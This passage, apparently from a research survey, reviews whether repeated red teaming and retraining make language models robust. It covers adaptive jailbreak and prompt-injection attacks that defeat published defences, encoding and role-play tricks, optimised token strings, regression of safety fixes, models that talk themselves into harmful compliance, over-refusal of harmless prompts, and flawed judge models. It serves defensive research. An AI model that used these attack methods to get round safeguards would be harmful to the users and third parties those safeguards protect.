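The failures that remained seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten examples that had beaten each filter, without knowing which filter each had beaten. The worst example against the original filter involved the loss of a hand, while the worst against the final filter only implied that a character's father had died. But the researchers' own attacks produced more severe examples than the contractors' had, involving direct injuries, partly because the researchers searched differently.

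Most of the examples that beat the final filter also beat the earlier filters. This is encouraging because it means that retraining mostly hadn't replaced old failures with new ones. The contractors were finding failures that had been there from the start but that they hadn't needed while easier ones were available.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports a much longer series, of 20 rounds. The model had to decide whether a sentence follows from a given paragraph, which is called natural language inference. The study used only ten paragraphs so that the model could improve quickly. In each round, crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences and earned a bonus for each one that the model misjudged but other workers judged correctly.

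Unlike most studies of red teaming, this one had a control. One group of workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, and another group tried to fool the original model throughout. Over the 20 rounds, the share of sentences that fooled the retrained model fell, while the share that fooled the original model stayed roughly constant, so boredom among the workers is unlikely to explain the fall.

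The model kept making new mistakes, even though the experiment covered only ten paragraphs. The researchers stopped at 20 rounds because the model's accuracy was levelling off. By then it had trained on nearly 700 examples per paragraph, yet it was right on only 84.4% of about 1,000 new sentences, written mostly by the researchers, compared with 93.2% for people. It still made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on sentences that workers had written without trying to fool a model, although those sentences had been the better training data for the first four rounds. On two public tests with different material, the 20 rounds brought no clear improvement over the starting model.

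Both experiments used small classifiers that predate current chatbots. The results show that repeated rounds can make failures harder to find for people who keep attacking in much the same way.

### What each side pays in computing power

Researchers can measure the effort behind an automated attack by the computing power it uses. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, took this measurement for attacks on classifiers built on open language models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Their main attack adds ten optimised tokens to a text, such as a spam email, to make the classifier mislabel it. The attack success rate is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

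In each round, the researchers attacked the current classifier and added 200 of the attacked texts to a growing pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary text. The pool resembles the repair loop's list of counterexamples, but it lacks the guarantee that comes with that list.

After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. These figures are for an attack of limited length, so they don't show that failures were running out. When the attack ran longer, its success rate rose smoothly against both trained and untrained classifiers.

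Howe and colleagues therefore asked how much computing power an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2%. Straight trend lines on their logarithmic scales correspond to a formula of this kind:

> A = c × D^s

Here A is the computation the attack needs, D is the computation the developer has used for adversarial training, and c and s are constants for a model of a given size. If s were 1, doubling D would double A. In the spam task, s was below 1 at every model size. With s = 0.5, for example, quadrupling D would only double A.

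Adversarial training increased the compute needed for a successful attack, but less than in proportion to the compute used for training. With the same relative amount of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually need less compute than attack, though this extrapolates beyond every model they studied. Size alone did not guarantee robustness. Without adversarial training, one spam classifier was easier to break than another with about a fiftieth of its parameters.

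The formula may also overstate the attacker's advantage, because the developer trains the model once, whereas the attacker in these experiments had to optimise a new string for each text. A person who finds a jailbreak that works on many requests doesn't have to repeat that work.

Training also made attacks harder only when they were fairly similar to those in the training data. The classifiers had trained on attack strings at the end of a text. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the string was placed 90% of the way through, and smaller models kept less. When the string came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably, whatever its size. An attacker could therefore avoid much of the added difficulty by moving the string.

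### Attackers who study the defence

Attackers can study a published defence and design attacks specifically for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

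Two of the defences add wording to the prompt that marks or repeats the user's real instructions. Against these two, a fixed set of prompt injections had success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Four other defences were filters. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

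Three of the defences train the model on attacks, so they are the closest to the red-team-and-retrain cycle. Attacks on one of them succeeded 2% of the time with the fixed set and 96% of the time with adaptive search. The other two, one against jailbreaks and one against prompt injection, failed in every case tested.

This is strong evidence against training on a fixed set of attacks and then concluding that the model is robust. It is weaker evidence against self-play like GPT-Red's, where the attacker keeps learning during training. Nasr and colleagues themselves think adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when it optimises the attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack it used.

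They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants together succeeded in all of them, so automated search alone would have missed failures in nearly a third of those cases.

Their experiments don't show how much extra work any defence made for an attacker. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break within a day is far less secure than encryption. That comparison is fair, but needing a day on a cluster would still stop many casual users. For the defences that only change the prompt, though, they noticed no measurable difference between the attacks that worked with the defence and those that worked without it, so those defences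 may have added very little work.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Many defences that did well on the company's fixed tests failed after small changes to an attack. Adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but the team does not call the model truly robust, because nobody can list all the possible attacks.

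The same team found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also follow an attacker's instructions better. Improving a model in other ways can therefore make failures easier to cause. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that Google's more recent filters, which use a model's internal vectors to detect misuse, do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

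### Searches against recent commercial models

People still find failures in commercial models when enough of them try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models. Each attack had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Of 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31, and every model failed at least once.

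Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 600 of them for a 95% chance of at least one success against the Claude model, and 34 against the Gemini model. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and reuse what works. Still, the 17-fold difference would matter to an attacker who can plant only a few emails before somebody notices, though much less to one who can automate the attempts.

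This compared companies' models at one time, not successive rounds of repair on one model. It can't show whether the lower rate came from red teaming or from something else Anthropic did.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes closer to a series, testing Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the last released in September 2026. An open model without refusal training wrote the attacks for 7,826 harmful requests, with no human expert involved. Five language models then judged the replies that a first automatic check had flagged, and a reply counted as a failure only if at least four agreed.

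In 2023, Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 34% of their requests by encoding them in Base64. Franco later tried six fixed disguises, including Base64, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and fewer than 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on each model succeeded. The models and requests differed, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that developers can nearly eliminate a particular kind of failure once it is well known.

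Attacks that put the request in a more persuasive setting did better:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, share of requests that succeeded | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| A single persuasive rewrite, share that succeeded | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Share of all these attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
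| A single rewrite, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

An earlier version of the study, with a different panel of three judges, put Opus 4.8's rate under adaptive search at 11.5%. The models' order was the same under the new panel's stricter rules, but when one or two judges' votes were enough, Opus 4.8 was weakest instead of Fable 5.1.

Fable 5 looks clearly better than Opus 4.8 in the first row, but it often returned no reply. When the models did reply, adaptive search succeeded about equally often against both. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from Fable 5 returning no reply more often, which stops attacks but may also keep legitimate users from getting answers.

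The rise in attack success from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is the strongest evidence against the claim that repeated rounds help. A single persuasive rewrite, which requires fewer resources than any of the other attacks except the fixed disguises, went from almost useless to nearly as effective as adaptive search. Part of the increase may come from the attacker, since Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. He considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. On child safety requests, however, the success rate of adaptive search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker would not explain.

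More than half of adaptive search's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step, and further steps added fewer and fewer. The average search effort therefore combines a few requests that succeeded almost at once with many that had not succeeded by the time the search ended.

The effort required also depends on the attacker's goal. Anthropic's bounty participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a single jailbreak that worked across ten target questions. Franco's program needed only one harmful answer to one request, and it attacked the models without a commercial product's additional filters. The same model could withstand the first kind of search for a long time and fail the second almost immediately, so a claim about expert hours per jailbreak means little unless the developer defines a jailbreak.

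### A series of measurements that could settle it

All of these searches were still finding failures when they ended, so there is no evidence yet that failures run out. Some tricks almost stop working, but attackers have so far found others.

There is good evidence that attacks take more effort after retraining when attackers keep to methods the training covered. The results from Ziegler's contractors, the language-inference workers and Howe's optimised strings all support this, as do OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 and its predecessors. For attackers who change their methods, the effort may rise very little. The results from strings placed at the start of a text and from attacks designed for particular defences support this, and Fable 5.1 suggests that a new release can even make some attacks easier.

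A developer could learn much more by keeping every version of a model and attacking them all in the same way. In each round, new attackers with a fixed amount of time or computing power would be randomly assigned to either the newest version or the original. The attackers would know how the defence works, and any automated attacker would be retrained against the version it faces. The same judges would apply the same threshold for harm throughout. The developer would also report how often each version refuses harmless requests.

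The main result would be the effort per new failure, including the effort of attackers who found none. Suppose ten attackers have 40 hours each. Two find a failure after ten hours and stop, and the other eight use all their time and find nothing. Counting only the successful attackers would give ten hours per failure, but the group spent 340 hours on two failures, or 170 hours per failure. The developer should also report failures of familiar kinds separately from failures of new kinds, because one could become harder to find while the other becomes easier.

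If the effort needed to find a failure rises for the newest version and stays level for the original, retraining is making failures harder to find. If it falls for both, the attackers are improving, and the ratio between the two versions shows how much of the defence is left. A ratio that stays near one would mean that failures are still as easy to find in the newest version as in the original. If failures were running out, more and more attackers would use up their budgets without finding any, and this would continue when later teams had larger budgets and new methods. Even then, the remaining failures might take more effort to find than anyone had put in.

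The series would need many rounds because Ziegler and colleagues' times with the tool, 13 minutes before three rounds and 26 minutes after, fit very different trends. After 30 rounds, finding a failure would take about 222 hours if every three rounds doubled the time, but two hours and 23 minutes if every three rounds added 13 minutes.

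## Whether earlier fixes survive later rounds

A red team looking for new failures can miss the return of old ones. If it tests role play in one round and encoded text in the next, nobody may notice that the role-play prompts work again. Software engineers call it a regression when an old bug returns or a change breaks something that used to work. For a language model, a regression can be an old jailbreak that succeeds again or a harmless question that the model now refuses.

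### Constraints and training data

Counterexample-guided repair keeps each old failure as a constraint, so the failure can't return in a later round. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, because the failure is at most one training example among thousands, and training can reduce the average loss even while the loss on that example rises.

Fixing one failure can undo an earlier fix, even in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model gives each prompt the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and refuses when the score is positive. It should refuse two harmful prompts, A = (2, −1) and B = (−1, 2). An earlier round fixed A and left the weights at (1, 0), but a red team has now found that B gets through. The loss on each prompt is log(1 + e^(−score)), and a training step on B alone changes the weights by (−0.6, 1.2), to (0.4, 1.2). B's score rises from −1 to 2, so the model now refuses it, but A's score falls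 from 2 to −0.4, so A gets through again.

| Weights | Score of A | Loss on A | Score of B | Loss on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before | 2 | 0.13 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.72 |
| (0.4, 1.2), after | −0.4 | 0.91 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

The step fixes B and lowers the average loss, but it breaks A. Weights of (1, 1) would fix both prompts, giving each a score of 1, and a repair with constraints would have to find weights like these.

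Adding A to the training data doesn't immediately prevent the problem. Training responds most strongly to the examples the model gets wrong, and at this point it gets A right. If the model trains on both prompts equally, with a learning rate of 1 on the sum of their losses, the next step still lowers A's score from 2 to −0.33. The step after that makes both scores positive. So the old example helps mostly after the damage has occurred, and only if training continues for long enough.

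A method called A-GEM comes closer to a constraint. It compares g, the change in the weights that the new data calls for, with g_old, the change that would help a stored set of old examples. If the two conflict, so that g · g_old is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

> g − (g · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) g_old

In the example, this turns the step (−0.6, 1.2) into (0.36, 0.72). A keeps its score of 2, and B's score rises to 0.08, which is just enough. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as ensuring that the loss on the stored examples doesn't increase. In a deep network this holds only approximately, for small steps, and it applies only to the average loss over the stored examples, so the loss on any one of them can still rise.

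### Old failures that return

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of later fixes undoing an earlier one. Their patch for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is a set of 50 learned vectors placed in front of every prompt's embeddings, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They trained a patch against toxic language, then continued training it against gender bias, and then against compliance with harmful requests.

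With the toxicity patch alone, the toxic rate on 120 prompts was 43%, compared with 100% for the unpatched model. After the two later stages, it was 85%. If the prompts were the same throughout, the first patch fixed 57% of them and at most 15% were still fixed at the end, so at least 74% of the fixed prompts produced toxic output again. The newest fix raised the rate of safe replies to harmful requests from 10% to 94%.

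Other ways of combining the patches did no better on toxicity. When Arif and colleagues froze each patch before adding the next, the toxic rate was 93%. When they averaged three separately trained patches, it was 99%, and the model also lost its protection against harmful requests. They tried replaying old examples, but their three-stage results don't separate the runs with replay from the runs without. A patch of 50 vectors must store all three fixes in only about 0.2 million numbers, so retraining a whole model might preserve earlier fixes better.

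Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, ran an attacker against a defender for two rounds and found no sign that the second round undid fixes from the first. The attacker started with strategies from ten research papers and learned from its successes. To limit forgetting, they started each round from the original model instead of the repaired defender, and trained it to refuse the jailbreaks collected so far.

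Role play and other fictional scenarios accounted for about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first round and less than 5% in the second. An older attack that disguises requests as computer code succeeded 68.5% of the time against the original model and never against either repaired version. The first-round attacker succeeded on 73% of goals against the original model and 4% against the first repaired version. Wang and colleagues don't report that attacker's success rate against the second repaired version, which would show directly whether the first repair lasted.

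Meta's four-round cycle is also mildly reassuring, because the violation rates on both fixed sets of prompts fell every round. But a falling average can hide regressions on individual prompts. If a round fixes 20 of 100 old failures and reopens five that an earlier round had fixed, the failure rate on those 100 still falls by 15 points.

Comparisons of released models give conflicting results. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted better. *PandaGuard* (2025) covered more developers and found that safety did not consistently improve with release date, and that Qwen3 could be less safe than Qwen2.5. Franco's tests of Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 likewise found that some attacks had become more successful.

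Even a developer who compares versions can miss a regression by choosing the wrong ones. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined the gap between the functionality and security of model-written code. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models, the gap widened at a middle version and narrowed by the newest, so comparing the oldest version with the newest would have shown only improvement. The widening appeared with 50 samples per task but not with one.

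None of these release comparisons shows that a particular repair stopped working. A new version may have a new base model and different training data, and the tests don't recheck failures that the developer had fixed.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Fixes can also disappear when a model is fine-tuned for purposes unrelated to safety. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Alssum and colleagues treat this as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. The problem matters particularly to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the customers choose the data. Some customers may also mean harm, and Alssum and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 100 malicious examples were enough to break a model's safeguards.

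Several rounds of training on harmless tasks can weaken a model's safety more than one round does. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on three tasks in sequence: code completion, German summaries and science questions. They used 5,000 examples per task and tried all six task orders. They then gave the models 240 plainly worded harmful requests, without any jailbreak.

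Averaged over the six orders, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral 7B. Every order left both models less safe than at the start, but the order made a large difference. Llama 3's rate after learning the science questions was 10.4% when it learned them first and 47.7% on average when it learned them last. A developer who tests each kind of training separately could therefore underestimate its effect later in a sequence.

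Some of this was a general loss of caution, which many users would welcome. After the training, Llama 3 refused 12.3% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they look suspicious, down from 72.4%.

Training on reasoning can also weaken refusals without making the model forget which requests are harmful. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after harmless reasoning training, models often recognise in their reasoning that they should refuse, then justify helping anyway. A small amount of safety training restored their refusals. This suggests the problem is easier to repair than outright forgetting, but until it is repaired, users would get the same harmful answers.

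### Replay and staying close to the earlier model

The obvious remedy is replay, or mixing old safety examples into all later training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to the 5,000 for each task: 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with proper answers.

They compared this with a method that trains the model to keep the scores it gave each possible next token on the same 500 examples before the later training. These scores preserve its earlier behavior, good or bad. The results below are averages over three of the six task orders. The XSTest figures cover only that benchmark's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones, as do those in OR-Bench-hard.

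| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | XSTest prompts refused | OR-Bench-hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before the tasks | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, with replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, keeping old scores | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, with both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3, before the tasks | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
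| Llama 3, tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3, with replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3, keeping old scores | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3, with both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Replay preserved Mistral's refusals and also taught it to refuse nearly all the harmful requests, about half of which it had answered at the start. But the model also learned to refuse two-thirds of the suspicious-looking harmless requests. Keeping the old scores had much milder side effects, but Mistral still answered 46.7% of the harmful requests. That method suits a model whose earlier behaviour was good, such as Llama 3 on harmful requests, and does little for one that was already unsafe.

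Replay causes fewer refusals of harmless prompts when the training data contains a higher proportion of harmless examples. In two of the task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral with both methods on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. With this mix, the model refused 11 to 15 percentage points fewer OR-Bench-hard prompts but also answered 1 to 6 points more of the harmful requests.

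Alssum and colleagues also found that keeping old scores worked best among the methods they compared, across three tasks and three families of model, though with only one later round of training. One of the alternatives, elastic weight consolidation, needs no stored examples. It adds this penalty to the loss:

> sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

F_i estimates how much the old safety behaviour depends on weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lets weights that matter little to safety change freely and keeps the others near their old values.

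In a red-team-and-retrain cycle, a penalty that keeps the new model close to the earlier one may make the new repair harder, because the earlier model contains the failure that the developers now want to remove. Keeping the old scores only on a chosen set of examples avoids some of this, because the developers can leave out prompts on which the old model failed.

### Good behaviour that safety training removes

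In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, scores on tests of ordinary ability barely reflected the extra refusals. Mistral's average code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every kind of training, even though one version refused 4% of OR-Bench-hard prompts and another refused 66%. Developers therefore have to measure refusals of harmless requests separately.

Average ability scores can also hide losses on individual tests. In Wang and colleagues' capability tests, the model averaged 56.2% before the two rounds and 56.3% afterwards. But its accuracy fell from 75.4% to 68.5% on school mathematics problems and from 60.1% to 54.1% on a test of following instructions. Its score on one programming test fell from 57.2% to 50.6%, while its score on another rose from 28.7% to 42.7%.

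Wang and colleagues included XSTest in the defender's training data to discourage excessive refusals. This may have helped, but XSTest was then no longer an independent check, and the capability tests don't measure refusals of suspicious-looking requests.

These side effects are common. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) found that defences against jailbreaks often make models significantly less useful, and training against perturbed inner vectors also lowered some capability scores. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses the defender's reward to counter these effects, as do the self-play systems of OpenAI and of Liu and colleagues.

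### When the attacker drops an old attack

In self-play, the defender can also forget earlier fixes because the attacker chooses much of what the defender trains on. Once the defender can resist a trick, the attacker gets no reward for it and tries something else. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker switch in this way in their smaller experiment. Its success rate dipped when the defender learned to stop a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another.

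From then on, the defender is no longer trained against the abandoned trick. Each update against the new trick can weaken the old defence, as the step on B weakened the defence against A. The two models can then cycle through the same tricks and defences while both appear to be learning.

*MAGIC* (2026) gives a guarantee similar to Liu and colleagues' theorem, but it uses an equilibrium in which the defender gives its best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The guarantee depends on play converging to that equilibrium, so it would not hold if play kept cycling this way.

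Wallace and colleagues' comparison of saved attackers and defenders mainly checked whether attackers forget. In a separate test more relevant to defenders, they replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT models it had not trained against. The attacks worked much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models than on later ones, in some cases nearly twice as often. Widespread regression would have produced the opposite pattern, although individual attacks could still have become effective again.

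A developer can reduce the risk of losing earlier fixes by keeping past attackers and training each new defender against all of them. For GPT-Red, OpenAI instead trained the attacker against many past defenders. Each saved opponent adds to the computing power needed for training. How much past attackers would help a defender keep earlier fixes is still largely unmeasured.

### Regression suites

Software companies keep the tests for old bugs and run them before every release. A developer can likewise try old jailbreaks on each new model and refuse to release it if too many still work. This release test is closer to a constraint than replay is, because improvements elsewhere can't make up for failing it. However, it only rules out bad models, and the developer still has to find a better one.

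Skye and Eam used gates of this kind when an AI agent repaired their Gemma model. They rejected any candidate that gave more help with harmful requests than the starting model or produced more harmful content on a chosen group of tests. They also applied the five-point limit on extra refusals. The agent's final choice met this limit on the questions the agent could see but not on the unseen ones.

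Repeated testing makes this outcome more likely. The unseen set had 116 harmless questions. A model that would refuse 7% of such questions in the long run has roughly a one-in-six chance of refusing five or fewer of the 116 and so meeting the limit. An agent that tries dozens of candidates on a set of similar size may well find one that passes by luck. Developers therefore need to hold back part of the suite until they have chosen a model, and replace that part once they have used it.

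Retesting only the original prompts also can't show whether the model learned more than their exact wording. *PatchBench* (2026) has a better design, which uses 400 manually verified jailbreak failures to test whether a repair also works when the prompts are paraphrased, reformatted or translated, without changing the replies to similar harmless prompts. It was built for activation patching, which alters a model's internal vectors as it runs instead of retraining it, but the same tests would suit a retrained model.

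Many chat models have a "refusal direction", the difference between their average inner vectors for harmful and for harmless prompts. Checking how far this direction has rotated can't replace running the prompts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how closely each model's direction matched the original, with 1 meaning no rotation. Mistral scored 0.74 after training on the tasks alone and 0.72 with replay, but it answered 70% of harmful requests without replay and 1% with it.

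### Testing every round's failures on every later model

Direct evidence over many rounds is thin. Wang and colleagues ran two rounds and Arif and colleagues three, and Meta's four-round cycle reported averages on fixed prompts. A developer could fill this gap by saving every model and every failure, then testing each round's failures on all later models. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

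| Failures found in | Model after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 4% | 5% | 18% | 31% |
| Round 2 | – | 3% | 4% | 12% |
| Round 3 | – | – | 5% | 6% |
| Round 4 | – | – | – | 3% |

The top row shows that the first round's repair is becoming less effective. The developer would miss this if it tested each model only on the newest failures, because the failure rates would then be 4%, 3%, 5% and 3%. The developer should also report how many individual fixed cases fail again, since new repairs can offset them in the averages.

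The experiment would take little effort compared with the search for failures. Twenty rounds with 500 failures each would fill 210 cells. With ten replies to each prompt, the total would be about a million replies, which a program could collect.

The developer should keep half of each round's failures out of all later training, so that the test doesn't merely measure how well the model remembers replayed examples. The developer should also rerun the saved attackers, because a model can resist an old prompt and still fail on a new one that uses the same trick. Training a parallel series of models without replay would show how much replay contributes, and testing every model on harmless prompts would show replay's side effects. The same judge would have to score every result, since a stricter judge in later rounds could make a lasting repair look like a regression.

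## Whether the judge of failures can be trusted

When a verifier reports a counterexample for an ACAS Xu network, anyone can check it by running the network on that input and comparing the five scores. A red team's report depends on a judgment about whether a reply breaks the policy. People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so another language model usually judges them. The developers train only on the replies this judge flags, so the cycle removes those replies, which may not be the ones that break the policy.

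### False alarms and misses

When a judge flags an acceptable reply, the developers train the model to replace a good answer with a more cautious one. Enough of these false alarms teach the model to refuse harmless requests. A judge can also miss a harmful reply, in which case the developers neither count the failure nor train the model to correct it.

Suppose 20 of a red team's 1,000 attempts get a harmful reply. The judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, so it reports 18 real failures and about 20 false ones. More than half of the reported counterexamples are spurious, even though the judge classifies about 98% of replies correctly. The table shows what the same judge would report at other stages of the cycle.

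| Real failures in 1,000 attempts | Real failures reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are false | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 16 | 8% | 19.6% |
| 20 | 18 | 20 | 52% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 92% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 2.0% |

As the model improves, it produces fewer real failures, but the judge still flags some safe replies by mistake, so false alarms make up a growing share of its reports. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, the reported failure rate never falls below 2%, even for a perfect model. Once most reports are false alarms, a developer who keeps training on them is mostly teaching the model to refuse.

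Misses do less damage if they are random, because a judge that misses a tenth of failures each time will probably catch a recurring one in a later round. But a judge may always miss the same kind of failure. Suppose 200 of the model's 1,000 replies are failures, the judge can recognise only 180 of them, and training removes those 180. In the next round the judge misses all 20 that remain and raises about 20 false alarms. The failure rate it reports, 2%, is correct by coincidence, but every reply it flags is a false alarm. A person who reviewed only the flagged replies would find no real failures and conclude that the model was safe.

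One can correct the reported rate if one knows the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from replies that people have also labelled. For failures, the correction is:

> true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of failures the judge catches and f is the share of safe replies it wrongly flags. In the example, (3.76% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) gives the true rate of 2%, but estimating f as 3% would give 0.9%. Estimating f from 300 safe replies labelled by people would still leave a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the correction is least reliable when failures are rare.

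*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can rank two models in the wrong order. This could happen between rounds of repair. Suppose a round lowers the true failure rate from 3% to 2% but also changes the style of the replies, so that the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%. A developer who kept using the old error rates would calculate that failures had risen to 4.2%.

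### How often judges agree with people

Early jailbreak studies often counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. One reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. They found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so a model that stops refusing may still give the attacker nothing useful.

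The StrongREJECT judge gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the reply is. Its developers compared nine automated judges with people on 1,361 replies, scored from 0 to 1. Judging replies by searching for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average and tended to rank the weaker jailbreak methods above the stronger ones. StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. A classifier from *HarmBench* (2024) did about as well on that measure. In its developers' own test, it agreed with people on 93.2% of replies, compared with 66.9% for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier.

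The more recent *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of labelled replies and found similar figures. On the first set, StrongREJECT was right 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. The best judge, JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, reached 92.3%. On the second set, a judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was right on 85.5% of replies, but only 64.7% of those it flagged were real successes. Only 73 of the 330 replies in this set were successes, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 78% of the time.

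*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives both error rates for the judge that FAR.AI uses on current commercial models. The judge flags a reply only if three automated scores, for compliance, relevance and harmful content, all pass their thresholds. On 600 attempts labelled by hand, it agreed with the labels on 89.0%, flagged 2.3% of safe replies and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. With these rates in the worked example, about 60% of the judge's reports would be false and five of the 20 failures would go unreported.

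The judge's error rate also varied by subject, with 33% of real jailbreaks missed in biology and 11.4% in computer security. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the questions in a field. That threshold guards well against false alarms, but if the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology question would score about 67% and not count as universal. The misses evidently aren't spread evenly, since FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Still, the judge may have missed some for its successor, so finding none is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

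### Judges that are misled

A judge's agreement with human labels on ordinary replies may not hold under attack. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite replies as stories without changing their content. People gave the rewritten replies the same labels as before, but the share of harmful replies that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. This matters for red teaming because role-play attacks often produce stories. In another test, the researchers surrounded harmful answers with harmless text. WildGuard, which had been the most accurate of the four judges, then missed every harmful answer.

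*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges did only slightly better than chance on replies to several kinds of attack. The title exaggerates the problem for ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But developers train on the flagged replies, so the result is still a problem for the cycle of red-teaming and retraining. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, although the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped.

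Attacks that make many attempts can benefit from a judge's false alarms, even if no one designed them to. If an attack counts as successful when the judge flags any one of 100 replies, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate will record a success 87% of the time against a model that never fails (assuming independent errors). *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that samples up to 10,000 replies per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

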